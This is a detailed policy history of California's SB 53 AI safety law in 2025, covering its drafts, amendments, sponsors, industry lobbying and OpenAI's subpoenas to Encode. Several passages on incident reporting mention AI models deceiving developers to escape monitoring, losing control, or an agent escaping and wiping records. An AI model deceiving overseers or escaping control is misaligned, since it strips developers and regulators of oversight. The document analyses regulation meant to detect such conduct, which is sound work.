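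The final version had more evidence of risk, a stronger warning against relying on compute alone and more emphasis on starting with a short list of reportable incidents. It also recorded complaints that outside evaluation was immature and had no agreed standards. Those complaints later helped determine when SB 53's audits would begin.

### The July bill

Wiener published the expanded text on 8 July and announced it the next day. He called it a "working draft" and asked for feedback. MultiState reported that in a social media post he summed up the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability". The bill would not make developers pay for harm their models caused, but it would fine them for breaking its disclosure rules.

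The timing was also good because, days earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have largely blocked states from enforcing their own AI laws.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July. By then Wiener had agreed to a second round of changes, most of which strengthened it. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett 2025) set out both versions. The bill had already cleared the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12 to 0, according to the privacy committee, which passed it 10 to 0.

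| Provision | Text of 8 July | With the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if annual gross revenue also exceeded $100 million |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
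| Power to redefine "large developer" | Attorney General, by regulation | Unchanged |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 15 days | Also to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation |

A developer's central duty was to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol", called a frontier AI framework in the final law. The protocol had to describe in specific detail how the developer tested for catastrophic risks, what it did to reduce them, how it protected unreleased models from theft and how it would respond to an incident. It also had to cover models the company used only internally. The committee added a requirement to describe the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous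 and what it would do when a model reached one. A developer also had to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the models it controlled, an ability SB 1047 would have required.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations determined which companies had to comply. Those companies' protocols then applied to all their foundation models, large or small, unless they explained why a model posed no material catastrophic risk.

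With each new model, a developer had to publish a transparency report containing the results of its risk assessments. If it had hired outside assessors, it had to disclose how much access they had, whether they were independent and whether it had limited what they could tell the public. The July 8 text required a developer to explain its decision to release a model only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, but the committee extended this requirement to every new model. Developers also had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, on a schedule they chose. They could redact trade secrets and security details but had to describe what they had removed and why.

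Reportable incidents included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control that caused injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke this. The committee added a requirement to report when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which would have alerted the state before any harm occurred. Members of the public could also report incidents. From 2027 the Attorney General would have produced an annual summary with names removed.

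#### Audits

The audit requirement came from the committee. Bennett argued that self-assessment without oversight was like letting students grade their own exams, and noted that the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had just passed, required audits while SB 53 did not. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it had substantially complied with its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge. The auditor would have had access to all the materials it reasonably needed. The 2030 start date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry four years to grow.

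The audit requirement in the July bill was already weaker than SB 1047's, which would have started audits in 2026 and made developers publish a redacted report. Under the July bill, developers would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, exempt from public records requests.

#### Rulemaking by the Attorney General

The Attorney General could have updated the definition of a large developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The new definition could have replaced compute with another criterion, such as a model's capabilities, but it had to stay limited to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he could only send the Legislature a proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the bill did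 not require the Attorney General to review the definition each year.

#### Penalties

Penalties depended on whether a developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. If neither was true, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. If one was true, the maximum was $100,000. If both were true, it was $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General could sue for these penalties.

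SB 1047's fines would have been much larger for expensive models. For a model whose training computing cost $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million in the July bill. But the July bill, unlike SB 1047, let the state fine a company for failing to publish a protocol even if nobody was in danger.

### Which of Newsom's objections the bill answered

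The July bill met most of what Newsom had asked for in his veto message, but not his first objection.

| Newsom's objection or demand | Design in July 2025 | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill had no empirical analysis behind it | Provisions drawn from the working group's report | Yes |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology | The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" | Yes, within limits |
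| Companies must adopt safety protocols | A duty to write, implement and publish one | Yes, but with no minimum standard |
| Bad actors must face severe consequences | Fines of up to $10 million | Partly |
| Strict standards applied to basic functions, whatever the setting | Disclosure in place of set standards | Indirectly, as there was still no test for risky settings |
| Selecting models by cost and compute misses dangerous smaller ones | The threshold of 10^26 operations stayed | No |

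The California Chamber of Commerce used the last gap to criticize the bill. In a joint letter to Wiener, which Bennett reproduced, the Chamber and other trade groups quoted Newsom's warning about smaller models and cited the working group's doubts about compute. They wanted the bill to cover models according to the risk they posed, regardless of who built them. They also argued that the bill ignored the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already present. The bill's defenders had a better answer to this second argument than to the first, because search engines do not pose most of the listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, in the same way.

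Bennett quoted the working group's warning against using compute alone and presented the $100 million revenue test as the committee's response, noting that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. This was an odd remedy, because revenue is a measure of company size, and the group had found tests of company size generally undesirable. The group did allow that a revenue threshold could make sense where the aim was to spare startups, as the committee's was. But the test also narrowed the bill further. A little-known company that used investors' money to train a very powerful model would have been exempt until its sales grew.

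Wiener probably had little choice, because Newsom had objected both that SB 1047 missed small developers and that it might curtail innovation. Covering more startups would have addressed the first objection but worsened the second, and it would also have created new opponents. SB 53's findings acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

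### A first step or the right design?

In public, the sponsors presented SB 53 as the right design. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote to legislators that the bill "thoughtfully implements the recommendations" of the working group and called it a commonsense approach. *Senate Third Reading* reproduces their letter, which matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the group's report and did not describe the bill as a compromise or mention a duty of care.

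The letter also described the burden on large companies as minimal compared with what they were already doing voluntarily. This was a useful argument against claims that the bill would drive companies out of California, but it raised the question of what the law would change. Senator Wiener's office later answered that turning voluntary commitments into law would hold every company to the same rules, so a company that had promised to publish its safety tests could no longer quietly stop.

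The sponsors may still have thought that disclosure was not enough. They were asking for votes, and few campaigners tell legislators that their bill falls short. They also wrote in the letter that SB 53 would help to "gather more evidence about" the risks, and new evidence could justify stricter rules. The July text's findings echoed SB 1047's central duty by stating that collective safety would depend in part on large developers "taking due care", although nothing in the bill would have let a court enforce this.

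## Who sponsored and backed SB 53, and what each group wanted

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the third sponsor changed from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the Secure AI Project. The wider coalition also changed, with Anthropic endorsing SB 53 outright and a group of child safety organisations joining late in the campaign. The main trade associations still opposed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor for changes that would have narrowed it, and used a lawsuit to demand Encode's communications about the bill.

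### The change of sponsors

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, the staff analysis for a vote on 8 April 2025, already listed all three new sponsors. At that point the bill contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Action Fund had never been a sponsor of SB 53, so it did not drop out in protest at the cuts Wiener made in September. It may have had little interest in such a small bill, or it may have lacked staff after Nathan Calvin, its lawyer on SB 1047, moved to Encode. Both explanations are guesses, because committee staff record who sponsors a bill but not why a former partner stays out.

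Neither the Action Fund nor its parent, the Center for AI Safety, registered support for SB 53 or opposition to it. Neither is listed as a supporter in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the 11 September hearing, or in the committee's July analysis. But committee staff quoted a textbook by the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on the dangers of persuasive AI and cited the center's public statement on the risk of extinction.

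The sponsors cared about different parts of the bill. In *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, Calvin told TechCrunch that having companies explain their precautions to the public and the government felt like a "bare minimum, reasonable step". The Secure AI Project based its case on the working group's recommendations.

Economic Security California Action's top priority was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. In its press release *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), the affiliated Economic Security Project described the market for computing power as dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and presented CalCompute as a public alternative. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, called the law an investment in computing power. That overstated the law, which only provides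 for planning the cluster.

Wiener was more modest about CalCompute in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview recorded after the signing. He said the law got "our foot in the door" and that the state still had to find the funding. More than one University of California campus had told him it wanted to host the cluster.

### What the registered supporters wanted

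Committee staff listed 56 supporters in September, although Encode appears three times under different names. The table groups some of these supporters by their main interest.

| Interest | Examples | Closest part of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| Labour | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, an iron workers' council | Seats on the CalCompute consortium; whistleblower protection |
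| Child and youth safety | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action | Public disclosure in general; nothing specific to children |
| Privacy | Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center | Whistleblower protection and disclosure; nothing on personal data |
| Whistleblowers | The Signals Network | Whistleblower protection |
| Research and small AI companies | University of California, Elicit, Scorecard | CalCompute |

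Most of the last column is inferred from what the groups do and what the bill contained, because few of them explained publicly which provision led them to support it.

The evidence of what each group wanted is best for the AI safety groups, whose concerns match the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. One provision went beyond what companies already did. It would require a developer to tell the state if routine testing showed that a model had given deceptive information about how well its safety controls were working, and the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Senator Wiener's office described this as the first requirement anywhere to report dangerous deception by an AI system. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, made a broader argument for the bill, saying that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than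 sandwich shops.

Unions stood to gain from CalCompute. The bill reserved seats for them on the consortium and required the consortium's report to consider how the cluster could give priority to existing public sector workers, many of whom SEIU represents. The state labour federation was not on the committee's July list but had joined by 9 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

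Oakland Privacy already supported the bill in April, before Wiener added the transparency rules, so its original reasons must have concerned whistleblowers, CalCompute or both.

Child safety groups' support is the hardest to explain from the bill's text, because SB 53 deals with catastrophes and would not stop a chatbot from harming an individual child. These groups seem to have wanted a precedent. Encode helped organise a letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The groups argued that children would be safer today if social media had faced similar basic guardrails from the beginning.

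Many of these groups seem to have joined late. Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, Design It for Us and several others appear on the Assembly's list of 11 September but not on the Senate's list from two days earlier. But Assembly staff also left out the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, both of which were on the Senate's list, so the exact dates when groups joined are uncertain. Even so, Encode was clearly still recruiting allies while the bill was on its way to Newsom.

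The small AI companies risked little by backing SB 53, since they don't train models anywhere near the 10^26 threshold. Their support was still useful against the claim that the bill would hurt startups. Darius Emrani, chief executive of Scorecard and a former self-driving car engineer, said transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could do the same for AI agents.

### How the bargaining worked

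Wiener changed how he dealt with potential opponents. In 2023 he had published an outline of what became SB 1047 and texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, some of whom he expected to dislike it. He told the podcast's hosts that he got very little feedback. He also sent drafts of the bill to people who called it reasonable and later opposed it. He said the fight that followed was "exceptionally painful" and cost him political supporters.

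For SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener waited for the working group. By his count, two of its three leaders had opposed SB 1047. He also dropped liability, which he said "didn't fly" the first time.

Encode said the governor's office had helped shape SB 53's final amendments, Johnson reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a CalMatters bill summary. Wiener, who had complained of the office's silence on SB 1047, thanked Newsom at the signing for "working with us to refine the legislation". The office's involvement was probably the most valuable change in the sponsors' position, because the Legislature had passed SB 1047 but Newsom had vetoed it.

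Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told KQED that the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations wrote to Wiener in July, asking him to let developers use their existing model cards, the documents many companies publish with a new model, in place of a separate transparency report. The September text allowed this, but it did not give developers the 60 days the groups had also requested to correct a violation before facing a fine.

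Wiener said that choosing the agency to administer a law causes "huge fighting" because interest groups favour some agencies and hate others, and the agencies often don't want the work. He settled on Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, after what he called "a process".

Most of the bargaining happened in private. Committee staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill in September to address "opposition concerns", but they did not say which person or company had asked for each cut. Encode did not tell CalMatters which amendments the governor's office had shaped.

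The sponsors' letters don't show whether the sponsors resisted Wiener's removal of the attorney general's power to update the bill's definitions, accepted it to get the bill signed, or never considered that power important. In their September analysis, Senate staff reprinted a letter from the Secure AI Project that still praised the power after Wiener had removed it. It is also unclear whether any particular concession won over Newsom, satisfied Anthropic or only softened the trade associations' letters.

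### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after Wiener published the final amendments and four days before the Assembly vote. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

Anthropic made its fullest argument for SB 53 in a letter to the Assembly committee. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic wrote that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies, but that as models became more powerful, each company would have a growing incentive to cut back its safety and disclosure work to keep up with the others. It argued that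 a law that applied to all of them would remove some of that pressure.

This argument is reasonable, and it also suited Anthropic. By its own account, the company already did most of what the bill required, so the law would require little change from it while binding any rival that wanted to disclose less. Anthropic had published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July 2025, the day before Wiener published the expanded bill. But Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reported that Anthropic saw gaps in the bill's computing threshold and favoured more detailed testing requirements.

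Anthropic was not on the list of registered supporters in July, when the bill still included independent audits. The timing of its endorsement could reflect a deal in which Wiener weakened the bill to win Anthropic's support, or it could equally reflect Anthropic waiting to see the final text before taking a position. In the letters and interviews cited here, no one involved has said that the endorsement depended on removing the audits.

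The endorsement probably changed few votes in the Legislature. SB 1047 had won 48 votes in the Assembly without one, and SB 53 won 45, although the number voting no fell from 16 to 7. The endorsement mattered more to Newsom, who had worried in 2024 about harming innovation. The sponsors could now point to a leading developer that called the requirements workable and wanted its competitors to follow them. Anthropic's letter also commended Newsom for his leadership.

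In August, before Anthropic backed SB 53, Dean Ball said the bill had a realistic chance of becoming law. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had opposed SB 1047. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quoted him praising the new bill's "respect for technical reality". His approval suggests that its narrower design alone had won over some critics.

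### Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations

Meta had opposed SB 1047. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson told KQED that the law was "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. KQED took this as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort. But Meta was not a registered supporter or opponent in September, and its praise came too late to help the bill pass.

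Accounts of OpenAI's position conflict. Johnson named the company among the bill's opponents, who wanted Congress to set a national policy instead. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Committee staff did not list OpenAI as an opponent, so Kwon is right as far as formal opposition goes.

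While SB 53 was still under negotiation, OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. Calvin objected that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements, as Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

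OpenAI reasonably wanted to avoid writing the same report twice, but its proposal would have removed much of what made SB 53 distinctive. Wiener's office pointed out that under the European rules companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish the plans. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that relied on the European code could have kept its plans from the public in California.

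The final law has a much narrower version of the idea, which lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if it is at least as strict. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced this provision. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. He also criticised California's approach and called for national rules, according to a DeepLearning.AI article, *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy*.

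In the same article, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage and that states should target harmful uses of AI, "not dictate how technologists build technology". The first complaint is weak because the heavier duties fall only on large developers, though a startup that trains a model above the threshold must still publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. The second complaint reflects a real disagreement about what the state should regulate, and the sponsors had lost a version of that dispute in 2024.

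Among the trade associations, the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended", which left them room to negotiate.

In a July letter, the Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would spend their time on speculative scenarios. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

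The California Chamber and its allies argued more carefully, comparing the publication of a developer's detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. By September they acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still objected to a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and to special whistleblower rules for a single industry. They also repeated their complaint that the bill missed dangerous models from small companies, which fit poorly with their requests for lighter duties on the companies it did cover.

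In their July letter, these associations also warned legislators about "competing viewpoints in industry" and the danger of giving some companies an advantage over others. AI companies were evidently divided even before Anthropic's endorsement made the split public.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

In August 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home with an OpenAI subpoena demanding documents. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees.

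The subpoenas came from a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. The dispute is over OpenAI's original nonprofit mission and its governance. Encode was not a party, but it had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the case.

OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. It also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI", as Hayden Field reported for The Verge in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Calvin said the demand covered his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, quoted Calvin's account at length in *OpenAI #15*.

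On 10 October, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. He told Goldman that he had waited because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the merits of the bill. He spoke out partly because Lehane had claimed to have improved SB 53.

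Kwon replied the same day that Encode's support for Musk in court, and funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He added that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, later said the aim was to learn who funded such groups and whether those funders owned stakes in competing companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

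Besides Encode, OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53. He received the subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

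Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, joined the criticism, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member who took part in the failed 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

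OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask who paid for Encode, which had taken a competitor's side on some points in court. Its demand for Encode's communications about SB 53 is harder to defend. Those communications might have been relevant if Musk had secretly used Encode to promote the bill, but the San Francisco Standard found in September that OpenAI had offered little evidence that he funded Encode. A full answer would also have shown OpenAI how the bill's sponsors were lobbying, and whom they were talking to, while the company was seeking its own changes. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

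Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded since. Lawyers who worked for free saved the group thousands of dollars, possibly tens of thousands. Calvin called this time the most stressful period of his professional life, but Encode kept campaigning for the bill until Newsom signed it.

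## What was given up in SB 53, July to September 2025

Wiener cut back SB 53 in two rounds of amendments, dated 2 and 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had strengthened the bill in July, listed 13 changes in its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September. The most important cut was the independent audits. Developers also no longer had to tell the state about a stolen model unless someone was hurt, and the attorney general lost the power to update the law's scope. But a few changes made the bill broader or firmer, and the industry did not get everything it asked for.

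### Two rounds of amendments

The first cuts came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. The committee puts costly bills on its suspense file and decides them all in a single session. SB 53 went onto the file on 20 August, and the committee passed it with amendments on 29 August by 11 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record *CA SB53* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento’s To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) reported that the committee had narrowed the bill.

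There is little record of who wanted which changes at this stage. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) for that day describe amendments in about a line, without giving reasons. Two days before the vote, however, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's tech opponents and trying to persuade Newsom to sign it.

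The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's floor analysis of the 2 September text gives the revenue threshold as $500 million and no longer mentions audits. That version of the bill still let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Wiener removed that power when he amended the bill again on the Assembly floor on 5 September.

The floor amendments were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee. At the committee's hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said the final round of amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and stakeholders. Neither man mentioned the audits, which had probably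 been removed in the first round. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, didn't mention them either, although her committee had added them.

The table compares the July text, including the committee's amendments, with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | July text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
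| Frontier developers below that revenue | No duties | A basic transparency report and incident reports |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explained why one posed no material risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Changing the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
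| Model reaches the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable the first time | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| False statements about risk | Banned if material | Same, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |
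| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to Cal OES |
| City and county rules on catastrophic risk | Unaffected | Overridden if adopted since 1 January 2025 |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

### Audits

The July text would have required yearly audits, each involving at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety. The attorney general would have received a summary within 30 days and used it for his annual public report.

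No company or trade group has publicly taken credit for removing the audits. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the privacy committee added the audits and advanced the bill "despite renewed tech objections". But the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote their July letter about a text without audits, and the audits were gone when they wrote again in September.

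The main argument against audits was that AI auditing was too new. Committee staff had answered it in July with the 2030 start date, and had argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when business alone does not. A legal requirement would have guaranteed auditors some customers. Without one, the shortage of auditors is likely to last longer, and opponents can cite the shortage again the next time a legislator proposes audits.

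Saving public money is also an unlikely reason for dropping the audit requirement, although the cut apparently came from a committee that reviews costs. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the state would only have had to read the summaries.

Nothing changes in practice until 2030. After that, the state will have no routine way to find out whether a developer follows its own framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks it, but SB 53 gives the office no new power to inspect the developer's records, so it will depend largely on what the developer publishes and what its employees report.

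Auditors would also have had to identify any part of a safety protocol that was too vague to test. This may be the greater loss, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, and the signed law has no other check on such wording.

### The revenue threshold

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted developers with revenue between those amounts from most of the bill, including the requirements to publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Committee staff had linked the $100 million figure to Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules but gave no source for the $500 million one.

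At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that the bill was "striking a balance".

The California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that revenue was the wrong test and that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. Their letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its final floor analysis, quoted the working group's warning that such tests "may inadvertently ignore key players" such as DeepSeek.

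The working group also worried that such tests could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this problem because a company must also have trained a frontier model, or begun to. The first worry is harder to dismiss, because a well-funded startup can train a very powerful model before it earns much. DeepSeek is a weaker example. It became known for building good models with relatively little computing, so the threshold of 10^26 operations might have excluded it whatever its revenue.

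Wiener partly addressed the objection on 5 September by creating two tiers. Every developer of a frontier model, regardless of revenue, must now publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The trade groups overlooked this when they wrote that the bill covered frontier models only if their developers earned at least $500 million.

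However, the law's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer in the lower tier that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

Wiener also dropped the requirement that a large developer's framework cover its models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This makes compliance simpler, but the law now does less to address Newsom's 2024 warning that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

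### Who can change the definitions

Under the July text, the attorney general could have lowered the computing threshold without a new law if developers had learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power.

The trade groups objected to this in their July letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They wrote that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. They said he lacked expertise in the subject and that major policy decisions belonged to the Legislature. They also suggested that an annual review by a legislative committee might keep the definitions more up to date, but did not endorse one.

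The signed law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and send recommendations to the Legislature. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes.

This is firmer than the July text in one way, because the department must carry out the review, whereas the attorney general only had the option. But the department's advice can't change the threshold unless both houses pass a new bill and the governor signs it, which would give AI companies another chance to lobby against any expansion.

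The trade groups had a fair point about democratic control, since deciding whom a law covers is a large power to give one official. The sponsors could have asked for a compromise, such as a regulation that took effect unless the Legislature rejected it. Neither side proposed this in its published letters.

Wiener also moved incident reporting from the attorney general to Cal OES. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor, while Cal OES and the Department of Technology both answer to the governor. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that Newsom's administration influenced the change. Cost was probably not the reason, since the Department of Justice had expected to spend about $2 million a year on its duties under the earlier text, and the estimate for Cal OES alone was in the low millions.

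### Which incidents count

The July text listed five kinds of critical safety incident. The signed law lists four, and three of them are narrower than in July.

The most important change weakened the requirement to report stolen model weights, which a thief can run without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model, the developer would have had 15 days to tell the state under the July text. The signed law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning would be of little use.

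The second change narrowed when developers must report a loss of control. The July version required a report if the model caused death, injury or property damage. Property damage alone no longer counts unless it exceeds $1 billion, which is the separate test for a catastrophe. Under this heading, a developer would not have to report an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and wiped a hospital's records if no patient was harmed.

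The third change narrows the rule on models that deceive their developers. The rule now applies only when the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers make that judgment themselves, at least at first.

Wiener removed the fifth category, which covered a model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The public may still find out about this from the transparency report when the developer releases the model. If the developer only uses the model internally, probably only Cal OES will find out.

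The trade groups had complained in July that the incident definitions were vague and that a developer could not report on systems run by other companies. They had not specifically asked for an injury requirement for theft. The best argument for the shorter list is the working group's advice to start with a few serious events.

But the working group also praised reporting systems in other fields for collecting reports of near misses, in a passage that committee staff had quoted in July. Such reports let people correct a fault before it kills anyone. The rule on deception is now the only one that clearly covers an event in which nobody has yet been harmed. Thefts of model weights are rare and serious, so keeping them on the list would have sent Cal OES few extra reports.

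Wiener also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which affects the rest of the law. The July definition covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". The signed law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a model step by step to shut down a power grid would therefore probably fall outside the definition, however many people died. Giving a human expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons still counts.

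### Penalties, internal use and other changes

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected few cases, because the $10 million figure applied only to repeated violations of the most serious kind. A first offender already faced at most $1 million. For less serious violations, the maximum went up. The July limit of $10,000 for a harmless, unintended lapse, such as a late document, is gone, as is the 30-day grace period. The only limit now is $1 million, with the amount depending on severity.

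This explains why the trade groups were still complaining about fines for paperwork errors after the maximum fine had been cut by 90%. A court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. But the fine is a weak deterrent to serious violations, where deterrence matters more. The smallest company that can face it has $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%.

The confidentiality of internal-use assessments is probably a bigger concession than the fines. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write code or do research. Committee staff argued in July that the most serious risks might appear at this stage, and the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of those risks. Developers now send summaries to Cal OES instead, and these are exempt from public records requests.

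The case for secrecy is reasonable, since an assessment of an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but the July text already let developers redact such material. The signed law allows the state to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the internal-use summaries. The trade groups still objected. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments would steal the summaries from Cal OES.

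The trade groups wanted the ban on false statements to apply only to companies that misled people intentionally or recklessly. Wiener gave them a narrower exception, for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless falsehood can still break the law.

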